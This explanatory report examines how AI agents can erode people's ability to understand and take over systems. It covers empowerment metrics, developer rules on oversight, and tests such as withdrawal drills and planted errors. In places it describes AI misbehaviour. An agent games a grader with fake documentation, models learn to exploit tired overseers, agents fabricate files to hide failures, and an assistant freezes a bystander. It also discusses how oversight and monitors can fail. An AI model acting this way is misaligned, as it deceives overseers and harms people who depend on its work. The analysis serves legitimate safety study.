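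The study shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less and doesn't get ahead of them, but not that the assistant made them more capable. The researchers didn't test whether participants understood the finished program, what they remembered later or how well they could program afterward without help, since the only session without an assistant came first. The simulated programmer can't be used to test these effects, because a language model with fixed settings doesn't lose skills when it stops practicing. People's preferences are also a poor measure of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?* that optimizing an assistant for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment.

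Empower may preserve the programmer's understanding better than an agent that writes everything, because the programmer still makes the less predictable choices. But it takes over routine work, which also gives the programmer practice. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that notice when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them, which would leave people with even less practice.

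Whether a choice counts as predictable also depends on the model predicting it. A stronger model can predict more of what an engineer would write, so at the same threshold it leaves her fewer decisions. An agent that could predict all of her decisions would leave her none to make, even if it always chose what she would have chosen.

### Power with and without the agent

A manager with an obedient agent can have a tax rule changed, the records exported or the whole system rewritten just by asking. On either measure, this manager is very powerful while the agent works, but may not be able to do any of these things if it goes offline. A score that only measures power while the agent is running therefore counts reliance on AI as the person's own ability.

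The invoicing example shows how large the difference can be. To apply Heitzig and Potham's formula, suppose the three later jobs are the only possible goals. With the agent, the engineers can do each job themselves or ask the agent to do it, whichever works better.

| Option | Engineers' power with the agent | Engineers' power without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 1.06 bits | 0.96 bits |
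| A: repair the code | 1.18 bits | 0.96 bits |
| B: rewrite for agents only | 1.28 bits | −1.29 bits |
| C: rewrite with documentation and practice | 1.28 bits | 0.73 bits |

If the agent's reward depends only on the first column of numbers, it has no reason to prefer C to B.

The gap between the columns, about 2.6 bits after B and 0.5 bits after C, measures how much the engineers rely on the agent. But the agent shouldn't try to minimize this gap, because it could do that by becoming less useful. The gap is smallest under option N, in which the agent does nothing. Rewarding the agent for the power the engineers would have without it makes more sense.

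Heitzig and Potham propose something close to this. They would have the agent plan as if it might stop working at any step, which would give it a reason to prepare people for its absence. They also suggest having it plan as if it might become corrupted and start working against people, which would give it a reason to limit the damage it could do.

In a simplified version of the first proposal, the agent is unavailable for a fraction *δ* of the time, and its penalty is the average of 1/*X* over the time with and without it. C beats B whenever *δ* is above zero, because the two are equally good while the agent is running. C also beats A if *δ* is below about 0.26. So if the agent is rewarded only for the engineers' power, the designer doesn't need a precise estimate of how often it will be unavailable. If the agent also earns the task reward, B regains its one-point advantage. With *δ* at 1%,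 the agent would then choose C only if the designer multiplied the penalty by more than about 54.

A designer could avoid choosing this weight by limiting how much power people can lose. Heitzig and Potham mention an agent that assists its principal in any way that doesn't reduce people's total power in the long run. If this rule were applied strictly to the power the engineers would have without the agent, it would forbid both rewrites. A rule that allowed a loss of up to 1 bit would permit C, which reduces the engineers' power by about 0.2 bits. It would forbid B, which reduces their power by about 2.2 bits, however much task reward B earned.

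Like a penalty on lost ability, these calculations depend on accurate estimates of what people can do by themselves. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could give the agent a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, and that its assumptions about people's behavior are especially prone to wishful thinking.

Records of how people use a system could provide a check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to estimate people's control from how often they reach the goal they are pursuing and how often they would reach it by chance. Suppose people pursue one of four equally likely goals and succeed 90% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%. The outcomes then reveal at least 1.4 of a possible 2 bits about what people were trying to do. A high figure is good only if the success rate is above chance, because a system that always delivered the wrong result would also reveal what people had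 wanted. Someone also has to record what people were trying to do. If the agent was running throughout, the records show only how much power people have with its help.

### When one person's power costs another's

Increasing one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an assistant, a user and a bystander on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of squares, and the assistant could move boxes that sometimes blocked their way. Its training rewarded it only for helping the user. The bystander counted as disempowered if their actions influenced future states less than they would have with an assistant that acted at random.

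The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, while others tried to infer the user's current goal and help with it.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
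| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made little difference when the assistant could only move nearby boxes, but a great deal when it was more capable. In the last row, the assistant that inferred the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximized empowerment calculated the user's future options by assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

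Maximizing empowerment was therefore safer for bystanders in these tests, but it still disempowered them in at least a quarter of the layouts. Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no need to go there. Similarly, if an agent works for the invoicing manager, the engineers are bystanders, and the agent might never write documentation because the manager wouldn't read it.

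Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and note that no weighting is obviously correct. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander could take, which gets harder as the number of bystanders grows.

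Heitzig and Potham's preference for equality is one way to set the weights, but it protects individuals less in large groups. With the 1/*X* cost, one other person's gains can never justify taking away someone's last choice between two options, but two people's gains can. If three people have two options each, the total cost is 1.5. Leaving one of them with a single option while giving the other two more than four options each brings it below 1.5. A designer can prevent this by raising 1/*X* to a higher power, which makes the agent more averse to inequality. Protecting one engineer's last choice against any gains to 1,000 customers who also start with two options each would require an exponent of about 10, by a result in the 2026 paper. An agent that strict might refuse a change that greatly helped all of the customers because it slightly hurt one engineer who had few options left.

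A power score could also count the influence engineers have because the company needs them, which a penalty on lost ability misses. If the list of goals included "get a pay raise" or "make the company correct its billing errors", the engineers' chances of reaching them might also fall under option C, since the company could then manage without them. The agent would then have a reason to keep the engineers necessary, which would conflict with the manager's power to run the company without them. Heitzig and Potham leave people's power over one another to future research. For now, the designer decides how much the engineers' bargaining power counts by choosing which goals go on the list.

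## Giving the agent written rules and training it to follow them

Impact penalties and power scores protect only what the designer thinks to include in them. Developers of language models can also describe the behavior they want in ordinary prose and train the model to follow it. OpenAI calls its published description the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

### From prose to behavior

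To train a model to follow a published document, the developer typically has it respond to many sample requests, has people or another model grade the responses against the text, and trains it to produce more responses like those that scored well. In a method called deliberative alignment, the model also learns to reason about the relevant rules before it responds. But the text is mainly for people, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Users and critics can tell a bug from a deliberate choice only if they know what the company intended.

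Written rules can cover cases that the formulas missed. Attainable utility preservation measured only the agent's own abilities, so it left out the engineers, and an agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent. Written rules can mention the engineers explicitly and forbid this workaround. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI has added a note telling the model not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. A written rule can also specify who may waive it and use words such as "proportionate" that nobody has turned into a formula.

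The drawback of written rules is that they rarely specify how much one consideration matters relative to another. In March 2026, OpenAI summarized its guidance on side effects as a list of considerations: minimize irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the objective, avoid bad surprises and favor approaches that people can reverse. The model has to balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. It must judge for itself whether one more point of task reward justifies the engineers' loss under option B, the rewrite that only agents can maintain, whereas a penalty with a weight of 10 would determine the answer.

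OpenAI limits this judgment with short examples that pair an acceptable response with a violation, often for a request near the boundary. Mowshowitz complains that several rules would already settle many of the new examples, so those examples teach little about hard cases. For the invoicing agent, almost any rule that mentions the engineers favors C, the rewrite with documentation and practice, over B. A more useful example would compare C with A, the repair.

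### OpenAI's Model Spec

Every principle in the Spec has a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override a root-level principle, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Developers who build products on the model can change developer-level principles. Users can override user-level principles, but only with an explicit instruction. Even hints from the context can override guidelines, which are the lowest level.

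OpenAI's Model Spec of October 29, 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a new root-level principle on human oversight. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model in the Spec, must remain corrigible and accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate when authorized people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The principle also covers people's control of future models. In the August version, OpenAI told the model not to aim to escape shutdown but did not include a separate section on oversight.

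According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT must also make its actions legible and flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also mentions a duty to make errors and risks visible. Legible actions would help the invoicing engineers follow what the agent did, but even with a perfect record of the rewrite, the engineers might not know how to restart the new system.

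The value closest to unaided ability is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. If a user wants to learn a skill and asks for something that would get in the way, GPT should briefly explain the tradeoff, without giving an unwanted lecture, and let the user choose between handing over the job and working on it together. This protection therefore depends on the user saying they want to learn, and the invoicing manager may never have thought about whether they do.

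Under the value of care, GPT should consider people who use or rely on its work, not just the user, and follow professional norms. It should also mention important tradeoffs when several approaches are acceptable and the user would probably want to compare them. These rules help the engineers. The choice between B and C is such a tradeoff, and most programmers would consider it bad practice to leave colleagues with code they can't maintain. That norm may weaken as more companies leave maintenance to agents.

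None of these principles directly covers a system that works well but no longer needs anyone to understand it. The oversight principle protects people's control over GPT and its successors, but it doesn't clearly extend to the programs GPT writes.

### A rule that users can waive

OpenAI changed "Control and communicate side effects" from a root-level principle in the August 2026 version to a user-level principle in October. According to 日本時事新聞, the new text requires GPT to get explicit and specific permission for a side effect that burdens the user far more than the request naturally implies, or that harms other people more than social norms allow. GPT should also explain tradeoffs between cost, speed and quality where necessary.

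A manager who wants to automate the engineers out of the process can therefore get the agent to do so by asking. This was probably true before the change, because a result the user requests isn't a side effect. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

Whether the principle is root-level or user-level may matter when permission is vague. Suppose the manager writes, "Do whatever it takes, and don't bother me with side effects." The agent would still have to control side effects under a root-level principle, but this instruction might be enough to switch off a user-level one. The instruction is explicit but not specific, so it doesn't meet the principle's standard for permission, but that standard is part of the principle the manager is trying to waive.

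Developers can waive user-level principles too. A firm that sells an invoicing agent could give it a standing instruction to skip warnings about maintenance, and the firm's customers might never see it. The engineers, who have the most to lose, may have no say at any level.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* discussed side effects mainly as a way that mistakes do damage. It warned that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse. It included controlling side effects, along with checking facts and admitting uncertainty, among the ways to limit the harm from "execution errors". Such errors are sudden and someone would soon notice them, unlike a gradual loss of understanding. Both this version and the new one contain the commitment that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used", but this is OpenAI's promise about how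 it will deploy its models, and it is too broad for an agent to use when deciding which rewrite to choose.

Since 2025, OpenAI has added duties to support oversight and strengthen people's abilities, but it has also made its rule on side effects easier to waive. The new duties probably matter more in the invoicing case, because an agent that explains the tradeoff gives the manager a chance to protect the invoicing engineers.

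### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution consists mostly of explanations meant to inform Claude's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec widened the difference.

Anthropic gives the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of its development. Claude may disagree openly or decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction.

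Anthropic also says Claude may have to take active steps so that people can oversee its work, because it works so fast and, in some areas, better than people can. When Claude helps develop AI, it should give heavy weight to making sure people can understand both its own work and the models it helps build. Option B would clearly fail that standard if the invoicing system were an AI model. For ordinary software, Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment.

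The test for acceptable reliance on AI is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that their reliance isn't in their interest. Anthropic compares acceptable reliance to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia. That trust makes sense only if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became unreliable. After B, the engineers would have trouble meeting the second condition, because they couldn't tell from the code whether the agent's work had become worse.

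The constitution also addresses part of the argument from need. People trying to seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and employees, whom AI could replace. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as some of those soldiers, officials and employees would have. This might preserve a check on the worst abuses of power, but it moves the power to refuse from people to an AI model. It also doesn't give the invoicing engineers any bargaining power, because a company that automates its billing isn't seizing power illegitimately.

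Like OpenAI's principles, these passages don't directly address a legitimate, well-run system that stops needing human understanding. An agent has to infer what to do from rules about related problems.

### Applying the rules to the invoicing case

Suppose the manager asks only for fewer failures and then can't be reached. Under OpenAI's Spec, the agent has to decide whether the engineers' loss is a side effect that burdens the company far more than the request implies. If so, B needs permission that nobody has given, and the agent should choose C or repair the old code. If the agent sees B as an ordinary design decision, it may choose B and explain the tradeoff in its report. The preference for reversible actions counts against B in either case, though the agent could partly satisfy it by keeping a copy of the old system.

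C has a smaller problem of the same kind, because practice sessions take up the engineers' time and nobody asked for them. The agent can write documentation without permission, but it should offer the sessions and wait for an answer. If the manager never replies, the company gets a documented rewrite that nobody has practiced on, and the engineers' chance of restoring service may be well below the 0.7 assumed for C.

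Anthropic's constitution leads to C more directly. Claude should consider standards that a user hasn't stated, such as staying with the programming language a project already uses. A company that employs three engineers to maintain its invoicing system probably expects them to be able to read the code. But this is a guess, and Claude might reasonably guess the opposite at a firm where agents already maintain everything.

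Suppose the manager asks for B: "Rewrite it so that agents can maintain it. The engineers don't need to understand it." Both documents lead to roughly the same behavior. The agent should explain that the engineers' chance of restoring service without help would drop from 0.8 to 0.1, and then do as the manager says. OpenAI warns in the Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Anthropic similarly allows Claude to voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed, but expects it to respect the user's decision. Neither company wants the agent to secretly write C and present it as B.

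An earlier instruction can complicate this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding, rather than order the cake immediately or flatly refuse. If the manager said in the spring that the engineers must always be able to run the system, the agent should ask a similar question about B.

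One version of B might also break the root-level rule on oversight. If the new system ran only with GPT inside it, the company couldn't replace GPT without stopping its invoices, and someone could call that indirect obstruction of correction. That description seems strained if the manager knowingly chose the arrangement, but it is much less strained if the agent chose it and the manager found out later.

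### A sample rule

A developer could address the gap in both documents with a rule like this:

> Before a major change to a system people rely on, find out who would have to repair it if no agent were available. Unless the person responsible has specifically agreed otherwise, make sure those people can still restore and correct the system without you. If you can't, explain what they would lose and wait for an answer before making the change.

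The rule is best as a user-level default, because at root level it would force the agent to refuse to help a company that had legitimately decided to do without its engineers. Even as a default, the rule is ambiguous in several places.

A rule about "major change" does not cover the ten small edits that together lowered the engineers' chance of restoring service from 0.8 to 0.3, unless the rule counts the total change since the engineers last ran the system unaided.

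The phrase "can restore and correct" doesn't specify how reliably or how soon the engineers must be able to do so. C leaves them with a 0.7 chance of restoring service, slightly less than before. The rule forbids C if it means "as well as before", but if it means "with any reasonable chance", it might even permit a rewrite that the engineers would need three months to learn. A company could specify that two of its three engineers must be able to restore service within four hours, using only the documentation. OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't choose such numbers for every customer, because a hospital and a florist have very different needs.

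It is also unclear who "the person responsible" is. The manager can agree to B on the company's behalf, but the engineers know better what the company would lose. If the agent asks only the manager, it may get permission from someone who doesn't understand that loss.

Finally, the agent judges whether it has followed the rules. It may believe its documentation is clear enough because the agent itself can follow the documentation easily. The students who programmed a game with an agent understood longer, more heavily commented programs less well, so an agent's opinion of its own comments is weak evidence that people will understand the code.

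### How rewards can undermine the rule

A model that has learned this rule also learns from every other reward in its training. Developers often train coding agents on problems that a program can grade by running tests on the finished code. No engineer has to maintain the result, so B and C pass equally well, and B takes less work. OpenAI requires GPT to treat the "side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like training. But this requirement won't teach the model much about engineers if nothing in the reward depends on them.

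The developer could add a grader that checks each result against the rule and subtracts points for violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B earns 10 points, C earns 9, and the penalty for a violation is 5. Training then favors C if the grader catches B more than a fifth of the time. An agent could also write B and add documentation that looks thorough but is useless in an outage. If this imitation of C earns 9.9 points and the grader catches it only 10% of the time, its average reward is 9.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.4, so training favors it over C. To prevent this, the developer would have to raise the penalty above 9 points or have engineers try out the documentation.

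Approval from people can cause a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop:

1. People who oversee agents get tired or lose track of the work, and approve it without much scrutiny.
2. Developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and use them in training.
3. The model learns to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
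4. This work gives overseers even less reason to look closely, so their scrutiny declines further.

Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has checked the work.

The loop might start once tired overseers do enough of the reviews. Suppose alert overseers approve 90% of detailed plans and 60% of oversimplified ones, because they notice what is missing. Tired overseers approve 70% of detailed plans, which take effort to read, and 95% of oversimplified ones. If tired overseers do half of all reviews, detailed plans are still approved slightly more often, at 80% versus 77.5%. If they do more than about 55%, oversimplified plans are approved more often, and training on approvals pushes the model toward them. If those plans then make overseers less attentive, the share of careless reviews keeps rising. A company that keeps enough of its overseers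 alert could avoid the loop.

Some evidence supports individual steps. Developers report approval fatigue, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt distant from the code they had to review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also cite a study in which users favorably rated conversations with Claude that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Other researchers have found agents hiding failures from users, for instance by fabricating files. These findings make it plausible that a model could learn to exploit an inattentive overseer.

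The loop as a whole is still a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't train an agent on approvals from tired people to see whether its plans became easier to skim. The strength of the effect would also depend on how much weight developers give to approvals, which they rarely disclose.

One objection is that training on people's preferences will correct the problem, because users can give low ratings to work that makes oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when those answers make them less skeptical. Developers also increasingly use AI models as graders. AI graders don't get tired, but using them makes human feedback less likely to catch errors the models share.

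Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people reviewed the work. For example, a company could plant known errors in an agent's output and use only the approvals of reviewers who caught them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. But an employer could learn a lot about its staff from this data, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that it could end up in performance reviews.

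### Whether models follow their rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against each of the guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. It used 2,360 prompts and focused on cases in which one of a developer's models judged whether another had followed that developer's rules. In those cases, the developer can't easily dismiss a bad result as an outsider's misreading. The study found significant and consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behavior. Those models are now more than a year old, and a judge from the same developer may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

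In March 2026, OpenAI released its own tests, called Model Spec Evals, designed to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI found that newer models complied more, and believes most of the improvement is genuine. A small part comes from grading older models against rules that OpenAI wrote later.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 Spec. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the company is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles. In March, OpenAI gave several reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

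That last problem is a particular concern for the sample rule. An agent might learn to add a paragraph about maintenance whenever it rewrites code, because graders reward it, but not learn to choose designs that people can repair. A grader reading the agent's response would think the rule was working, and the engineers would find out otherwise only when they had to restart the system themselves.

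## Measuring whether people can still understand and take over

Before an outage happens, a company can test whether its engineers can restart the invoicing system by taking the agent away for an afternoon and asking them to try. Researchers have tested doctors and students this way, but apparently not teams that rely on agents to maintain their systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Companies will probably use proxies too, because they are cheap, but a proxy is only useful if someone has compared it with what people can do.

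### The withdrawal test

The most direct test takes the agent away and compares people's performance with what they could do before it arrived:

1. Choose the people who would have to take over and the tasks they would face.
2. Before the agent starts work, record how often and how quickly they succeed without it.
3. Repeat the test at intervals with the agent withdrawn.
4. Compare any change with the change in a group or system that the agent didn't touch.
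5. Act if the result falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

The company should test whoever is on call that day, because a team that chooses who takes the test will send its strongest engineer. The tasks should include the three later jobs in the invoicing example and something less predictable, such as noticing that an instruction from the sales department makes no sense. The engineers can work on a copy of the system, with faults chosen at random from a large pool so that no round is easier than another.

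Companies are most likely to skip the second step, and they can't do it later, because once an agent has rewritten the code, nobody can measure how well the engineers knew the old version.

The company should also block access to AI during the withdrawal instead of relying on instructions, because some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI when told not to.

The best comparison depends on which loss the company suspects. Suppose the same engineers also take a test on a system no agent has touched. If only their invoicing results get worse, they have probably lost knowledge of the invoicing system, but if both results get worse, their general skills may be fading. Subtracting one change from the other would hide a decline in general skills, so the company would also need a group of engineers who don't use agents, and such groups are getting hard to find.

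### An example with 12 drills

Suppose three engineers each do four repair drills on the invoicing system, with a four-hour limit per drill. They do the same on a shipping system that no agent has touched, and repeat everything six months later. The numbers are invented.

| Result of 12 drills | Invoicing: before | Invoicing: after | Shipping: before | Shipping: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times they restored service | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
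| Average time of successful repairs | 60 min | 50 min | 64 min | 66 min |
| Average time, counting each failure as four hours | 90 min | 145 min | 108 min | 124 min |

When failed repairs are counted as taking the full four hours, the engineers slowed by 55 minutes on the invoicing system and 16 minutes on the shipping system. If only successful repairs are counted, they appear to have become faster on invoicing, because they now fix only the easy faults.

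The drop from ten successes to six could still be luck, because a drop at least this large would happen about one time in ten even if the engineers' ability hadn't changed. The next table shows how many drills each round needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, if the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Engineers' true chance of success falls from 0.8 to | Drills needed in each round |
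|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 250 |
| 0.5 | about 37 |
| 0.3 | about 15 |
| 0.1 | about 8 |

Eight drills are enough to detect the damage from option B, the rewrite that only agents can maintain. Detecting the small loss from option C, the rewrite with documentation and practice, would take more than 80 drills per engineer in each round, and by then the engineers would know the new system very well. Measuring repair times can detect smaller changes. If every repair succeeds and usually takes an hour, give or take half an hour, about 28 drills per round would be enough to detect a slowdown of 20 minutes.

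The company can run fewer drills if it compares each round with a fixed standard instead of an earlier round, because luck then affects only one side of the comparison. Suppose it acts whenever the engineers restore service in seven or fewer of 12 drills. If their true chance of restoring service is still 0.8, this happens 7% of the time. If their chance has fallen to 0.5, it happens 81% of the time. A company that tests every quarter would have a false alarm in about one year out of four. That seems acceptable if acting means pausing the agent's larger changes and scheduling more practice.

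Developers could detect smaller losses than any single customer can. If 100 companies each ran three drills per round and shared the results, the 300 drills would probably reveal an average fall from 0.8 to 0.7. They would also represent engineers in general better than 300 drills by the same three people.

Testing people also gives them practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. The drills are therefore useful even when the results are unclear. But good results apply only to engineers who get drills, so the company shouldn't assume that the engineers responsible for its untested systems would do as well.

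### What other measures can detect

Few companies will run drills every week. Between them, they can use measures that cost less but leave more out.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal test | Large losses of ability on the tasks tested | Small losses and tasks nobody thought to include |
| Review time and override rate | Reviewers who may have stopped checking | Whether attentive reviewers understand the work |
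| Planted errors | Reviewers who overlook known kinds of fault | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Recorded explanation | People who don't grasp the main ideas | Whether they could make a repair |
| Benchmark for models | Bad habits in a model's replies | What happens to people over time |
| Automated rating of conversations | Risky patterns across many users | Losses that no conversation mentions |
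| Count of who can decide | Shifts in formal power | Whether those people know what they are deciding |

### Watching the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs in how people review an agent's work. Reviewers may spend less time per review while approving just as much, or spend no more time on complicated work than on simple work. They may disagree with the agent less often as the day goes on. They may also stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

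All of these can have harmless explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spells out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. So a fall in review time may just mean that the company has better tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

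The override rate, or how often people reject what the software proposes, is even harder to interpret. Hospital software warns doctors about drugs and overdue care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) notes that people blame fatigue when doctors override many of these alerts. With agents, the worry is that tired people override too little. A falling rate could also mean that the agent has improved, and the rate alone doesn't show which overrides were right.

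Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the company knows the correct response. Airports have used this method for decades. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes X-ray machines that insert fake images of threats during ordinary baggage screening and alert screeners who miss one. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

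When software does most of the checking at a company, a high overall detection rate can hide how well people perform. Suppose AI monitors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws and people catch two of the remaining ten. The combined rate is 92%, but it doesn't measure how many of the 100 flaws people would catch if the monitors failed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, with particular attention to the reviewers. The company would also need to run some tests with the monitors off.

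The same paper proposes timing three stages: from an agent's action to the monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. The last of these times comes closest to measuring whether people can take over, but only if they make the fix themselves.

Errors of omission may be the hardest to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may find omissions hard to catch too, and an agent can do some of the worst damage to engineers' understanding through omissions, such as dropping the comment that explains an odd tax rule.

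Litvak didn't measure false alarms. A company should count them, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted error. Planted errors can also be too easy to recognize. Some of the artificial images at airports contain telltale flaws or show unrealistic scenes.

Someone who catches a planted error was paying attention but may not be able to repair it, so the company could ask them to try. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The company could adapt this by asking an engineer to write down what a change should do to a sample invoice, then comparing that prediction with the result. This would provide a small test of understanding during ordinary work.

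### Asking people to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests authors' understanding directly by requiring a 20- to 30-minute video with every submission to its 2027 conference. In the video, an author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

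STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but a human author has to be visible and give the talk. The video can't introduce new claims or supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

This test takes the committee fairly little time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so watching every video once would take between 555 and about 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. But viewers can't ask the authors questions. An author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and a paper with six authors needs only one who can explain it. The committee calls its new policies experiments. STOC's *Call for Papers* says authors will hear the committee's decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the videos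 help it identify authors who don't understand their papers.

A company could make the test harder by adding questions. After an engineer explains how an order becomes an invoice, a colleague could ask what happens if a foreign customer returns half the order. This would take half an hour and wouldn't require a copy of the system. It would quickly reveal a confused engineer, but an engineer who explains the design well might still be slow to restart the system.

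### Testing the model

Developers can also test whether a model tends to support people's control over their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors, with 500 simulated user messages for each behavior. The table shows the average scores.

| Behavior | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
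| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an odd personal value and a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | One false claim in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, for example, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

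One language model wrote the messages, and another graded each reply by subtracting points from ten. In the learning test, a reply lost seven points for giving the full solution and four for including no guiding questions. To check the grading, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The model's grades matched the average human rating moderately well, and more closely than individual raters' scores matched the average of the other raters.

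Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the worst at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. These models are all more than a year old, but a drop this large is a good reason for developers to repeat the tests with every release.

The benchmark measures how a model replies to a single message, not what happens to a person. Its learning test also covers only users who ask for guidance, so a model could get a perfect score and still choose option B for a manager who just wanted fewer failures. An agent also shouldn't always do what the learning test rewards. During an outage, an engineer who asks for the restart command needs the command, not a guiding question. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves say developers shouldn't optimize models for the scores.

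### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analyzed 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

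Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to mention it.

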